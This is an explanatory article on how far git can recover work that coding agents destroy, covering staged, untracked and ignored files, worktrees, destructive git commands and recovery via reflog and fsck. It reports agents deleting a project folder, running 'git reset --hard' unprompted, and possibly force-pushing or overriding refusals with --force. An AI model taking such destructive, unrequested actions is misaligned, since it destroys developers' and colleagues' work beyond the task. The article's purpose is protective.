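# Can git undo a coding agent's mistakes?

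## What git records and what developers expect of it

Git is the standard version control system in software development. It stores snapshots of a project's files so developers can see how the files changed and return to an earlier state. A coding agent uses a language model to carry out a task described in plain words, editing the project's files and running commands on the developer's machine until it finishes or someone stops it. Many developers let agents work with little supervision because they expect git to restore whatever breaks. Whether it can depends on what git had stored before the agent went wrong, and on whether restoring files is enough to repair the damage.

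### A coding agent on a developer's machine

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a machine, it needs a program around it, which developers call a harness. In *How coding agents work*, a chapter of his online guide to programming with agents, Simon Willison defines a coding agent as software that acts as a harness for a language model. Anthropic uses the word the same way. Claude is the model, and Claude Code is the harness that opens files for it, executes its commands and controls which ones may run.

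The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model returns a tool call, the harness runs it and sends back the output, and the model returns the next call. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, describes agents as software that can "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as popular examples. An agent repairing a failing test might search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again, without human input between steps.

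Those commands run as the developer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a session started in a project folder can access the files there and use the terminal to run any command the developer could, including build tools, git, package managers and scripts. If the harness starts a command that deletes a folder, the operating system checks the same user account as if the developer had typed it. According to David Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the agent can also act beyond the machine by controlling a browser in which the developer has already logged in and connecting to outside services under the developer's identity.

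Developers can restrict what an agent can do. A permission rule in the harness can block a command, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system limits the files and network addresses that commands can access. Soldani distinguishes both from written instructions in a project file, which he regards as a preference that the model may or may not follow. Writing "never delete anything" in such a file does not change the agent's permissions.

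### One file, from the disk to the remote

Git keeps its records in a hidden folder named `.git` inside the project folder. The project's ordinary files on disk form the working tree. When a developer creates a file called `prices.py` in a project that already uses git, the file exists only in the working tree. `git status` lists it as untracked, which means that git has no copy of its contents. According to Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository*, git leaves untracked files out of its snapshots until someone explicitly adds them, so that build products and similar clutter are not included by accident.

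When a developer runs `git add prices.py`, git copies the file's contents into its object database, the store inside `.git`, and records in the index, also called the staging area, that this content belongs in the next commit. There are now two copies, both on the same disk. If the developer or an agent edits the file afterwards, the stored copy stays as it was, the newer version exists only in the working tree, and `git status` lists the file twice, as staged and as modified.

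`git commit` records the contents of the index as a commit, which is a snapshot of all tracked files with an author, a time, a message and a pointer to the previous commit. The snapshot leaves out any edit made to a file after it was added to the index. The `-a` option lets a developer skip `git add`, but only for files that git already tracks, so new files are still left out.

A commit lets git find the stored copy of `prices.py` again and helps protect it from deletion, without making a third copy of the text. According to Git's documentation of its data model, git never deletes an object that it can reach from a branch, a tag or a similar reference, but it may delete objects that it can't reach. Stored objects never change, so when a developer "amends" a commit, git writes a new one and leaves the old one in the database. Git can still find the old one through the reflog, a local log of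 the commits that a branch has pointed to.

So far, everything is on one machine. `git push` sends the commit to a remote, a copy of the repository elsewhere, often on GitHub. It does not send uncommitted edits or the reflog. Anyone who clones the remote gets the full history along with the current files.

If somebody edits `prices.py` once between `git add` and `git commit`, the copies lie like this:

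| After this step | Working tree | Object database in `.git` | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving version 1 | version 1 | nothing | nothing |
| `git add` | version 1 | version 1 | nothing |
| Saving version 2 | version 2 | version 1 | nothing |
| `git commit` | version 2 | version 1, in a commit | nothing |
| `git push` | version 2 | version 1, in a commit | version 1, in a commit |

Every command in the table succeeded, but version 2 still exists in only one place. This can easily happen with a coding agent, because it may edit the same file many times between two commits.

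### How people state the belief

Developers trusted git to undo mistakes before coding agents existed. GitHub published a guide called *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* in 2015. Tower's git tutorial *Undoing Things* tells learners that they "actually can't mess up". Git's own introduction says it is hard to do something that a user cannot reverse, but its next sentence makes an exception for uncommitted changes and recommends regular pushes to another repository.

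Willison's *Using Git with coding agents* carries the belief over to agents, telling readers that "everything in git can always be undone so there's minimal risk" in trying new things. He wrote this about ways of merging two lines of work, where it holds up well because a merge leaves the earlier commits in the database. Later in the chapter he is more careful, saying that the agent can "probably" find lost code if git had already stored it, in a commit or with `git stash` (which sets unfinished changes aside inside the repository). In context, his sentence is about what git has stored, but a reader who remembers only the first half of it will take it to be about the whole project.

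The advice to use git often comes after a developer has lost work. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, Saw_Moe reported that an agent had deleted a web application's source folder with a Windows command that removes a folder and everything in it. The explanation of what went wrong is the agent's own, pasted into the post. One user replied, "Always use git with agentic workflows", and added that a week without a backup or a push was far too long. The advice to push is the more useful part, because if the developer had run git inside that folder and never pushed, the command would have deleted the `.git` folder too.

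Another developer in the thread lost work early on despite using git and now commits at every build. At the end of each release he combines those commits into one and pushes it to GitHub, which he says keeps his project safe "even if" an agent deletes the whole drive. His last release would survive, but he would lose any commits made since then, because they exist only on the drive.

Git does almost exactly what some other requests need. In *Good vibe-coding prompts*, a forum thread, a Codex user asked for a prompt that would reverse a large change across several HTML, CSS and JavaScript files, because the agent struggled to restore them all together. One answer was to keep backup files. Another was to use git, which can apply or undo a change to many files as a unit. If the developer commits before the agent starts, git can return all the files to that commit.

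Some guides go further and make git's undo a routine part of the work. In April 2025, Y Combinator, the start-up investor, published a video on "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write most of the code from plain-language requests. A written summary of *How To Get The Most Out Of Vibe Coding* (2025) advises committing often and using `git reset --hard` aggressively after failed attempts. This is sensible because bad code piles up when a developer keeps prompting on top of a failed attempt, and starting clean takes less work than another repair. Glasp's *How Can You Maximize Vibe Coding Benefits?* (2025), a summary of the same video, calls version control the "safety net" that makes the method possible. The developer behind conjuringcode describes doing this in *do over*. After a dozen rounds in which Claude made things worse, he had it write down what they had decided to build,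 then reset the project and delete all changes since the last commit. He then began again in a new session.

`git reset --hard` is a dangerous way to undo an agent's mistakes. It moves the current branch to a chosen commit and makes the project's tracked files match it, which discards any uncommitted edits to those files, including the developer's own. adamj.eu's *Git* (2024) calls it "as destructive as a Git command can be" and recommends `git reset --keep` instead. Following Y Combinator's advice to commit before each attempt limits the loss to the agent's failed work. A developer who resets without having committed first may also lose their own edits.

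Agents also run the command unprompted. In jpaul.me's *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* (2026), the writer asked an agent to tidy a branch's history, and it ran `git reset --hard`, dropping a commit he had made an hour earlier. He calls this "survivable", and for a commit it normally is, because the reflog still lists it. Uncommitted edits would not have been in the reflog.

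Soldani's handbook devotes a chapter to protecting work with git, and he tells readers to use it for durable history before they let the agent run on its own. But he ends the chapter with a section called "Recovery is broader than the repository", which says that git does not cover untracked files, outside databases and services, stored secrets, actions in a browser, published material, or local settings that the project's `.gitignore` file excludes. A developer can close some of these gaps by adding a file and committing it, but that doesn't work for a customer database or a sent message, which was never a file in the project.

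He doesn't accept the harness's own undo function as a solution either. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each prompt and can rewind to it, but checkpoints only track edits made with the agent's file tools, so it can't restore a file that only a shell command changed.

### Two claims and four conditions

Git can restore content that somebody committed, provided a copy of the history survives. Advice sometimes shortens this to the broader claim that git can restore anything a coding agent breaks, which few of the people above would defend if asked directly. For example, eChai Ventures' *AI coding* (2026) describes git to founders who do not write code as "unlimited save points". That description is true only for founders who commit before every AI change, as the guide tells them to.

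Git's documentation supports the narrow claim. According to *Undoing Things*, users can almost always recover what they committed, even from a deleted branch, but will probably never again see what they lost without committing it. The claim also needs the condition that a copy of the history survives, because the history is, as Willison notes in passing, "just files on disk".

Git can undo an agent's mistake when four conditions hold together.

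1. Git recorded the content. A commit is the dependable way to do this, though CodeRefinery's *Undoing and recovering*, a teaching text, also counts content that has only gone through `git add` as almost always recoverable. Files that a project deliberately keeps out of git, such as settings with passwords, fail here from the start. So does any version that came and went between two commits.

2. The record still exists. History that a branch leads to does not expire, so if an agent commits bad code on top of good code, the good code stays available for as long as the branch does. A commit that has dropped off its branch is on a clock. By default, according to Git's configuration reference, reflog entries for such commits last 30 days, against 90 for the rest, and git's clean-up command then deletes unreferenced objects once they are more than two weeks old. Anyone who can run commands in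 the repository can shorten these periods to nothing, and that includes the agent.

3. A copy lies where the agent's commands did not reach. Usually the local `.git` folder is that copy: the agent spoils some source files, never touches the database, and one command brings the files back. If the agent deletes the whole project folder, only a remote or another backup will do. A remote is out of reach only if the agent cannot write to it, and an agent with the developer's credentials may be able to replace the history there with a force-push. Soldani therefore wants pushing to be a separate step that a human performs. That protects the remote, but it also leaves the newest commits on the one machine where the agent is working until the human gets round to it.

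4. The harm consists only of changed files. Suppose an agent writes a script that removes a table from a live database, and then runs it. Git can delete the script, or restore the version from before the agent edited it. The table is still gone, and whether it comes back depends on whoever runs the database having kept a backup.

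## Files that git never recorded

Most project folders contain some files that git has never stored. Wizard Zines' *losing your work*, a comic about git, explains that "some parts of git are MUCH safer than others" and that commits on a branch are among the safest. A file that nobody has added to git is in none of those parts, so git has no copy to restore.

### Why a file can have no copy

The simplest case is a new file that nobody has added to git. A coding agent building a feature may create a dozen such files, and they exist only on disk until the agent or the developer runs `git add`.

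Git also leaves out untracked files that match a pattern in `.gitignore`, a text file in the project. The command `git add .`, which adds everything in the current folder, skips them. Git's documentation lists two more places for patterns: a personal file in the developer's home directory, which applies to every project, and `.git/info/exclude`, which applies to one repository. Git may therefore ignore a file that the project's own `.gitignore` doesn't mention. Running `git check-ignore -v` followed by a file name prints the pattern responsible. Patterns have no effect on files that git already tracks, so if a developer committed `settings.json` last year and adds it to `.gitignore` today, git still tracks it.

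Unstaged edits to a tracked file also exist only on disk. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They give uncommitted work as their example of a partial loss.

Git covers only the files in its own working tree. Shell settings, login keys and neighbouring projects lie outside it, and an agent running with the developer's permissions can change them all. Among the cases of actual harm or demonstrated attack that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42% involved harm outside the project. People seldom post about sessions that went well, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents cause such harm.

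Claude Code also keeps some of its own files outside the repository. According to Soldani, it saves notes about the project and the developer's preferences under `~/.claude/projects/` in the home directory, and does not share them between machines. He advises putting stable facts about the project in reviewed, version-controlled files instead.

### Why ignored files are often the hardest to replace

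Git's guide to recording changes recommends `.gitignore` mainly for files that programs generate, such as logs and build output. Losing those does little harm, because the developer can run the build again. But developers also use `.gitignore` for files that no command can regenerate, and git treats both kinds the same.

The usual example is `.env`, a text file of settings that a program reads when it starts, often including passwords and keys for outside services. Teams keep it out of git to keep the keys private, so each developer may have the only copy of their own version. If the file is lost, the developer can normally get new keys from the services that issued the old ones. But if the developer generated a key to encrypt stored data, nobody can read that data without it.

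SQLite, a database engine, keeps a whole database in one ordinary file. If that file is lost, the code can usually recreate the database's structure, but the rows may have come from weeks of testing by hand. Uploaded images and documents are also hard to replace if the developer didn't keep the originals. A developer who loses a trained model has to train it again, and may not get the same model back without the original data and settings.

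Private instructions for agents are easier to rewrite if the developer remembers them. Soldani's starter `.gitignore` excludes `CLAUDE.local.md`, which holds personal preferences for one project, and `.claude/settings.local.json`, which holds personal settings for the harness.

The loss of an ignored file is also easy to miss. If the developer has committed everything else, `git status` prints "nothing to commit, working tree clean" both before and after an agent deletes `.env`, so the developer finds out when the program fails to start.

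### An example repository

For example, a developer keeps a small web shop in a folder called `shop`. The developer has pushed the first commit, which contains `.gitignore` and `pay.py`, to a remote, but not the second, which adds `cart.py`.

Since then an agent has edited `pay.py` and created `tax.py`, and the developer has run `git add tax.py`. The developer has written ideas in a new file, `notes.md`. Two more files match patterns in `.gitignore`. The `.env` file contains the key for a payment service and the location of the database, and `dev.sqlite` contains test orders that the developer typed in.

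| File | State | Copy in the local `.git` | Copy on the remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cart.py` | committed, not pushed | yes, in the last commit | none |
| `pay.py` | committed and pushed, then edited | the version before the edits | the version before the edits |
| `tax.py` | staged, never committed | yes, in the object database but in no commit | none |
| `notes.md` | untracked | none | none |
| `.env` | ignored | none | none |
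| `dev.sqlite` | ignored | none | none |

If an agent deletes the whole `shop` folder, including `.git`, a fresh clone from the remote brings back only one of the six files, `pay.py`, without its latest edits. If the agent deletes the six files but leaves `.git`, git can restore `cart.py` and `tax.py` in full and the old version of `pay.py`, but no git command can bring back the other three.

### Making the inventory in any project

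Three commands show which files in a project are in the same position:

```
git status --short --ignored
git stash list
git log --oneline --branches --not --remotes
```

In the example, the first one prints:

```
 M pay.py
A  tax.py
?? notes.md
!! .env
!! dev.sqlite
```

Each line starts with two characters. According to Git's manual page for `git status`, the first shows how the index differs from the last commit, and the second shows how the working tree differs from the index. The `M` in the second position before `pay.py` therefore means the file on disk contains edits that git has not stored. The `A` in the first position before `tax.py` marks a new file whose contents are in the index. If the agent edited `tax.py` again, the line would begin with `AM`, and git would have only the earlier version. Two question marks mean a file is untracked, and two exclamation marks mean it is ignored.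 Git has no current copy of either kind. `cart.py` doesn't appear because it matches the last commit.

This list can be incomplete. By default git prints only the name of an untracked or ignored folder, so `!! data/` may stand for one file or thousands. Adding `--untracked-files=all` lists each file. Some developers with very large projects set `status.showUntrackedFiles` to `no` because searching for untracked files takes time. That setting would hide `notes.md`, but `--untracked-files=all` overrides it.

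`git stash list` prints a line for each set of changes saved with `git stash`, and prints nothing in the example. An ordinary push does not send stashed changes. By default, `git stash` leaves out untracked and ignored files.

The third command lists commits that are on a local branch but not on any remote branch. In the example it prints one line, for the commit that added `cart.py`. `git status --branch` also counts unpushed commits, but only for the current branch, and only if that branch is linked to one on the remote. Both commands compare against a local record of the remote, which may be out of date until someone runs `git fetch`. If a project has no remote, the third command lists its entire history, which exists only on that machine.

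It's best to list untracked and ignored files before an agent starts, because the list won't include any that a command has already deleted.

### Ways to cover the gap, and what they cost

Committing more often is the easiest remedy. It protects `pay.py`, `tax.py` and, once someone adds it to git, `notes.md`. Pushing also protects these files and `cart.py` against the loss of the disk. Frequent commits fill the history with half-finished work, but the developer can keep them on a separate branch and combine them later.

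A hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the session, can automate this. Soldani warns that a hook that commits and pushes at the end of every session can publish secrets, broken work, generated clutter or changes from the wrong branch. For those who still automate, he recommends a dedicated branch, credentials with limited rights and checks before each push. He tells readers who commit manually to open untracked files and check `git diff --staged` first, because plain `git diff` doesn't show the contents of new files.

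None of this applies to the two ignored files. Committing `.env` as well would be a bad remedy, because git would keep the secrets in its history, and anyone who made a full clone, even years later, would get the keys too. Deleting the file in a later commit doesn't remove it from the earlier ones. Neither does `git rm --cached`, which stops git from tracking a file but leaves it on the disk.

To remove the file, the developer has to rewrite the history and replace it on the remote, and even then other people's clones still contain it. The developer should change the keys in any case because, as Zhong and colleagues write, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". Keeping the repository private reduces the risk only while it stays private and everyone with access protects their copy.

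The names of the settings in `.env` are safe to commit. Soldani's starter `.gitignore` makes an exception for `.env.example`, which by convention lists those names without the real values. It won't bring back a lost key, but the developer can use it to see which keys to replace. Similarly, committing a script that fills `dev.sqlite` with test orders is usually better than committing the database itself, which git can't merge and which may contain real people's details.

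Developers can also encrypt secrets with tools such as SOPS or git-crypt and commit the encrypted files, which git can then restore like any others. They have to keep the decryption key somewhere else, because the encrypted files are useless if the only key was on the disk that failed. If there's also a plain `.env` next to the encrypted one, editing only the plain file leaves the encrypted copy out of date. Old versions stay in the history, so when someone leaves the team, the others have to change every secret that person could read.

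A secret manager avoids most of this by storing passwords and keys in a service, and programs fetch them from it when they start. Losing `.env` then matters much less, and an administrator can withdraw one person's access without sending new files to everyone else. But somebody has to run the service or pay for it, and the program may not start without a login and a network connection. If an agent overwrites a key there using the developer's login, recovering it depends on whether the service keeps old versions.

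Ordinary backups are the only method here that covers all six files, along with the files outside the project. They also run least often, so an hourly backup misses a file that an agent creates and deletes between two runs. The backup will contain the secrets, so it needs encryption. An agent can also delete a backup stored on a disk that the developer's account can write to.

Databases need extra care because a program may write to the file while the backup is copying it. A developer can make a consistent copy of a SQLite database by running `sqlite3 dev.sqlite ".backup dev-copy.sqlite"` before the backup starts.

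Claude Code's built-in checkpoints are no substitute for any of this. They miss files changed only by shell commands and most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for parts of a task. Soldani also notes that untracked and ignored files need separate care.

A developer working alone can protect against all the losses in the example with frequent commits, regular pushes and an hourly backup. A team has more reason to pay for a secret manager, since its members have to share keys anyway.

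### What a second worktree copies

Some developers give an agent its own folder to work in by creating a git worktree, an additional working tree attached to the same repository. Running `git worktree add ../shop-agent` inside `shop` creates a folder called `shop-agent` next to `shop` and a new branch of the same name, starting from the last commit.

The new folder contains `.gitignore`, `cart.py` and the committed version of `pay.py`. It doesn't contain `notes.md`, `.env`, `dev.sqlite` or the edits to `pay.py`. Conductor's *Files to copy*, documentation for an app that runs agents in worktrees, describes new worktrees as starting "with tracked files only", but some tracked files can be missing. Git counts `tax.py` as tracked because the developer has staged it, but the new folder doesn't contain it because each worktree has its own index.

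A separate worktree protects the original files reasonably well from an agent's ordinary edits, but commands in the new folder still run as the developer and can reach the old one. The two folders also share one history. According to Git's manual for worktrees, the new folder's `.git` is only a small file that points to the main repository, and the worktrees share their branches. They also share stashed changes, so an agent that deletes a branch or a stash from its own worktree deletes it for the developer too. If the agent deletes the original `shop` folder, it deletes the history as well.

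Without `.env`, the program in the new folder probably won't start, so several harnesses can copy ignored files across. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code copies the ignored files listed in `.worktreeinclude` into every new worktree. Cline, another coding agent, uses a file of the same name but copies only files that also match `.gitignore`, to avoid duplicating tracked files. Conductor has a setting for the same purpose.

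Copying `dev.sqlite` gives the agent its own database. But `.env` contains the database's location, and if the developer wrote it as a full path, the program in the new folder will open the original database in `shop`. A relative path avoids this. The copied `.env` also contains the same payment key, so a mistake in the agent's program can still affect the same outside service.

The greater danger to ignored files comes when someone removes the worktree. Unless the user adds `--force`, `git worktree remove` stops with an error if the folder contains untracked files or changes to tracked ones, but ignored files don't trigger the error. In *worktree remove*, his message proposing the command, Nguyễn explained that untracked files and staged entries are "considered precious" and prevent removal, but that "Ignored files are not precious". In an older revision of Git's source code, the check runs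 `git status` in the folder and looks for any output. Ignored files don't appear there by default, so they don't stop git from deleting the folder and everything in it.

That is fine for build output, but in the example it also deletes the agent's copies of `.env` and `dev.sqlite` without a warning. It would also delete a model the agent had spent all day training, if the model was in an ignored folder. Anything the agent committed survives on the `shop-agent` branch, because the branch belongs to the shared repository.

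The check also depends on the user's settings. If `status.showUntrackedFiles` is `no`, that version of the code finds no untracked files, so those files are lost too. Git's developers concede in a comment beside the check that their reliance on these settings "may be a bad one".

When the check does work, its error message creates a risk by suggesting `--force`. Szeder, a git contributor, tried to remove a worktree that contained a single untracked file. Git refused, with a message that called the folder "dirty" and ended with "use --force to delete it". He had the message changed to mention untracked files, because someone looking for modified files would have found none. The hint about `--force` stayed, at least in the older source code. A person might look at the files first, but an agent trying to finish a clean-up may just rerun the command with `--force`.

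A developer can lock a worktree with `git worktree lock`. Git then refuses to remove it unless someone passes `--force` twice, but the lock doesn't stop an ordinary command from deleting the folder.

Before removing a worktree, it's worth running `git status --short --ignored` inside it and moving anything valuable elsewhere. `git worktree list` prints the location of each worktree. Checking only the main folder isn't enough, particularly with Claude Code, which creates its worktrees under `.claude/worktrees/` inside the project. Anthropic recommends adding that folder to `.gitignore` to keep its contents out of the main folder's status, but this also hides any unsaved work there.

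Commits need checking too if the developer created the worktree with `-d`, which starts it without a branch. Removing the worktree also deletes its reflog, as Nguyễn pointed out. The commits may still be in the object database, but no branch or reflog leads to them. Running `git branch keep-this` inside the worktree before removing it creates a branch at the latest commit, which keeps the commits in the shared repository.

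## Git commands that discard work, and what can be recovered

Several everyday git commands delete files or edits in normal use, and a coding agent can run any of them. The table shows the effect of each command in the `shop` folder, always starting from the same state: `cart.py` committed but not pushed, `pay.py` edited but not staged, `tax.py` staged, `notes.md` untracked, and `.env` and `dev.sqlite` ignored. `HEAD` is git's name for the current commit and `HEAD~1` for the one before it. Files that a row doesn't mention stay as they were.

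| Command | Gone from disk, still in git | Way back | Gone from disk, no copy in git |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | `tax.py` | `git fsck --lost-found` | edits to `pay.py` |
| `git reset --hard HEAD~1` | `cart.py`, `tax.py` | `git reflog`, then `git branch`, for `cart.py`; `git fsck --lost-found` for `tax.py` | edits to `pay.py` |
| `git restore .` or `git checkout -- .` | nothing | none | edits to `pay.py` |
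| `git clean -fd` | nothing | none | `notes.md` |
| `git clean -fdx` | nothing | none | `notes.md`, `.env`, `dev.sqlite` |
| `git stash` | edits to `pay.py`, `tax.py` | `git stash apply` | nothing |
| `git stash -u` | edits to `pay.py`, `tax.py`, `notes.md` | `git stash apply` | nothing |
| `git push --force` | nothing | not needed locally | nothing, but the remote can lose commits |
| `git filter-repo --force`, told to remove `cart.py` from the history | nothing | none | `cart.py`, `tax.py`, edits to `pay.py` |
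| `rm -rf .git` | nothing | `git clone`, for pushed commits only | nothing, but the local history, index and stashes are gone |

In the first row, the reset deletes `tax.py` even though the developer never committed it. According to Git's manual page for `git reset`, the `--hard` option removes tracked files that the chosen commit doesn't contain, and staging `tax.py` had made it a tracked file. Staging also stored a copy of the file, which makes recovery possible. Git would have stored a copy of the edits to `pay.py` too if the agent had run `git add pay.py` before the reset.

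`git restore .` and its older form, `git checkout -- .`, overwrite files on disk with the versions in the index. They don't change `tax.py` because its versions on disk and in the index are the same. Neither command asks for confirmation, and the reflog records neither because no branch moves. In an example in Git's *Stashing and Cleaning*, `git status` lists a modified file with a hint to use `git checkout -- <file>` "to discard changes in working directory", so an agent that wants a clean folder sees the command along with the list of files.

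`git restore --staged tax.py` changes only the index, so the file stays on disk. But the file is then untracked, so a later `git clean` would delete it. Adding `--worktree` resets the file to the last commit both in the index and on disk, which deletes `tax.py`, as a hard reset does.

### Why a hard reset spares `.env` and `git clean -fdx` deletes it

`git reset --hard` compares the index with the chosen commit and changes only files that appear in at least one of them. `.env` and `notes.md` appear in neither, so the command leaves them alone whether or not `.gitignore` lists them.

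`git clean` deletes files that are not in the index, from the current folder downwards. It skips ignored files unless you add `-x`. The `-f` flag is the confirmation that git requires by default, and `-d` extends the search to untracked folders. Git's manual page recommends `-x` for removing build products, possibly together with `git reset`, to test a clean build. In `shop`, running both commands would leave only what the last commit contains.

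A capital `-X` deletes only ignored files. The manual also describes it as a way to rebuild from scratch but "keep manually created files". In `shop`, it would keep `notes.md` but delete `.env` and `dev.sqlite`, although the developer typed the contents of all three.

A hard reset can still destroy `.env` if it goes back to a commit that contains the file. Suppose a developer committed `.env` by mistake, then ran `git rm --cached .env` and added the file to `.gitignore`. If an agent later runs `git reset --hard` to a commit from before that fix, git overwrites the current `.env` with the old one. Git's current manual warns that the command "may overwrite untracked files", and an older version said that untracked files in the way are "simply deleted".

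Resetting to the newer commit then deletes `.env` from the disk, because the first reset made it a tracked file again and the newer commit doesn't contain it. The old version is still in the history, but the keys that the developer has changed since then are not. Checking out the older commit with `git checkout` also overwrites `.env`, because by default it replaces ignored files without asking.

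### Finding a lost commit

After `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, `git log` no longer shows the commit that added `cart.py`. The reflog still lists it:

```
$ git reflog
8a07be3 HEAD@{0}: reset: moving to HEAD~1
c2f41d0 HEAD@{1}: commit: Add cart
8a07be3 HEAD@{2}: commit (initial): Add payments
```

The newest entry is at the top. The reset moved the branch to `8a07be3`, and the line below it gives the identifier of the lost commit, `c2f41d0`. Three commands bring it back:

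```
git branch rescue c2f41d0
git diff main rescue
git merge rescue
```

The first command puts a new branch on the lost commit, the second shows what the commit would change, and the third adds it to `main`. jpaul.me mentions a quicker way, a second `git reset --hard` to the lost commit. That also restores `cart.py`, but it discards any uncommitted edits made since the first reset, so the branch is safer.

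Before moving a branch, `git reset` saves its old position as `ORIG_HEAD`, so right after a reset, `git branch rescue ORIG_HEAD` recovers the dropped commits without a search. `ORIG_HEAD` holds only one position, so if an agent runs two resets in a row, the second overwrites it, and the developer has to use the reflog to find the commit that the first one dropped.

Each worktree keeps its own log for `HEAD`. If the agent worked in `shop-agent`, running `git reflog` in `shop` won't show its resets, but `git reflog show shop-agent` will, because worktrees share the logs of their branches. Deleting a branch deletes its log too, but `git branch -D` prints the identifier of the branch's last commit, and the harness usually keeps that output in the session transcript.

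If the reflog is missing, `git fsck` can search the object database for lost commits. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates this by resetting away two commits and deleting `.git/logs`, the folder that contains the reflog. `git fsck --full` then lists the newer one as a "dangling commit", meaning that nothing points to it, and creating a branch on it brings back both. The list contains only identifiers, so the developer may have to open several with `git show` to find the right one. When the reflog exists, `git fsck` treats the commits in it as still in use and doesn't list them without `--no-reflogs`.

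### Finding staged content and stashed changes

`tax.py` was never in a commit, so the reflog has no entry for it. The developer can ask git to write out every piece of content that nothing points to, and then search the results for a word that the file contained:

```
git fsck --lost-found
grep -l "vat_rate" .git/lost-found/other/*
```

According to Git's manual page for `git fsck`, the first command writes the contents of each such file into `.git/lost-found/other/`. It names each copy by its identifier because git records file names in the index and in commits, and the reset removed `tax.py` from the index. The `grep` command prints the name of the matching file, which the developer can copy back to `tax.py`.

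If the agent staged `tax.py` several times, each version is a separate file in that folder, and the developer has to compare them. Having every staged version can be useful when an earlier one was better than the last. A version the agent never staged won't be there, though one of Claude Code's checkpoints may contain it.

Stashed changes are easier to recover. `git stash apply` restores the latest stash and keeps it on the stash list, while `git stash pop` restores it and removes it from the list. If an already tracked file had staged edits, both commands restore them as unstaged unless the user adds `--index`.

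People sometimes conclude too early that a stash has lost a file. In September 2025, Aly (2025), in *Bug report*, told git's mailing list that an untracked file had disappeared from a stash. D. Ben Knoble replied that the file was there. Git keeps untracked files in a separate part of the stash, which `git stash show` doesn't display by default. Aly withdrew the report. In `shop`, after `git stash -u`, this command restores only the notes:

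```
git restore --source='stash@{0}^3' notes.md
```

Knoble also suggested `git stash branch <new-branch-name>`. It creates the branch at the commit where the stash was made and applies the stash there, so later changes to the project can't conflict with it.

The greater risk is that an agent drops a stash it takes for clutter. A dropped stash disappears from the stash list and the reflog, but its contents stay in the object database. `git stash drop` prints the stash's identifier, which the developer can pass to `git stash apply` to restore the changes. `git stash clear` deletes every entry and prints nothing, so the developer has to run `git fsck --unreachable` and search the commits it lists for messages that begin with "WIP on", git's default label for a stash.

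### How long the copies last

Git's clean-up command, `git gc`, works only on what is inside `.git`. It keeps everything reachable from a branch, a tag, the index, the stash list or the reflog, and by default deletes anything else older than two weeks. *Maintenance and Data Recovery* describes the deleted objects as "a few months old", which overstates how long Git keeps content that was staged but never committed.

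The grace period starts when git stores the content. Suppose the developer staged `tax.py` three weeks ago and an agent resets the project today. The index protected the stored copy until the reset. The copy is already more than two weeks old, so the next clean-up can delete it. Anyone who needs to recover staged content should do it the same day.

A lost commit stays recoverable for longer. If the agent drops the `cart.py` commit on 1 March, the reflog protects it until 31 March, when the default 30 days end. The first clean-up after that can remove both the reflog entry and the commit, because the two weeks have also passed. Stashes still in the stash list don't expire by default.

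These are minimum periods. Git checks from time to time whether a clean-up is due, which according to Git's documentation means around 7,000 loose objects (those not yet packed together) or more than 50 packfiles. A small project like `shop` may not reach either threshold for years, so it's worth looking for an old commit even after its period has run out. But a tool or agent may have run the clean-up command in the meantime.

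`git gc --prune=now` deletes unreachable objects without the two-week wait. If an agent ran it after the hard reset in the second row of the table, it would delete the stored copy of `tax.py` but keep the `cart.py` commit, which the reflog still protects. If someone had first run `git reflog expire --expire=now --all`, it would delete the commit too. Both commands appear in advice on shrinking a large repository, so an agent could run them when the developer has only asked it to save disk space. Developers who want to keep everything can set `gc.pruneExpire` and `gc.reflogExpireUnreachable` to `never`, but the repository will then keep growing.

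A commit can still be recovered after the branches and tags that lead to it are deleted. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan et al., 2026) tested coding agents on real bugs from open-source projects. Each project's history contained the original developers' fix, which an agent could have copied. To remove that commit and everything after it, the researchers first deleted the branches and tags, but `git show` followed by a commit's identifier still printed the deleted commits. They then ran `git gc` with immediate pruning and checked whether any of the later commits remained. In 12 runs some did, and the researchers stopped those runs before the agent started.

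This is good evidence that commits outlast the branches that contained them, though the researchers don't report an agent finding a deleted commit. They later excluded five runs in which an agent had used `git show` on an old commit that touched the right files, but those commits were in the history the researchers had left in place. Agents can evidently use git to look up old work, so an agent that has just deleted a branch may be able to find its commits again, as long as nobody has pruned them.

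### Rewriting history

Developers rewrite history to remove something from every commit, such as a leaked password or a huge file. How much survives depends on the tool. *Maintenance and Data Recovery* uses the older one, `git filter-branch`, to remove an archive of about 5 MB committed by mistake. The old commits remained, because `filter-branch` keeps references to them and the reflog lists them. Deleting those references and the reflog and then running `git gc` still left the archive on disk as a loose object, and only `git prune --expire now` removed it. A developer who changes their mind after `filter-branch` can therefore usually go back.

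`git filter-repo`, a separate program that has largely replaced `git filter-branch`, automatically runs a hard reset after rewriting the commits, then empties the reflog and prunes with no grace period. In `shop`, the hard reset would discard the edits to `pay.py` and delete `tax.py` from the disk, and the pruning would then delete git's stored copy of `tax.py`. This would happen whichever file the agent wanted to remove from the history.

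The program refuses to run in a folder like `shop` because it expects a fresh clone, where there is nothing to lose. `--force` overrides the refusal, but an agent should never use it in the developer's own folder. The agent can instead run the program in a new clone and leave the original untouched until somebody has checked the result.

### What a force-push overwrites

Suppose a colleague clones `shop`, adds `ship.py` and pushes the commit, and the developer hasn't fetched it. When the agent tries to push the `cart.py` commit, the remote rejects the push because its branch contains a commit that the developer's branch lacks. The usual fix is to fetch the colleague's commit and combine the two. If the agent adds `--force` instead, the remote's branch moves to the `cart.py` commit and no longer contains `ship.py`. Nothing changes in the developer's folder, which never contained `ship.py`,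 so the developer may learn of the loss only from the colleague.

The colleague's clone is the best place to look, since it still has the commit. After fetching, the colleague can merge the work into the new branch or rebase it on top, then push again. Any other clone that fetched the commit before the force-push also works, including one on a build server.

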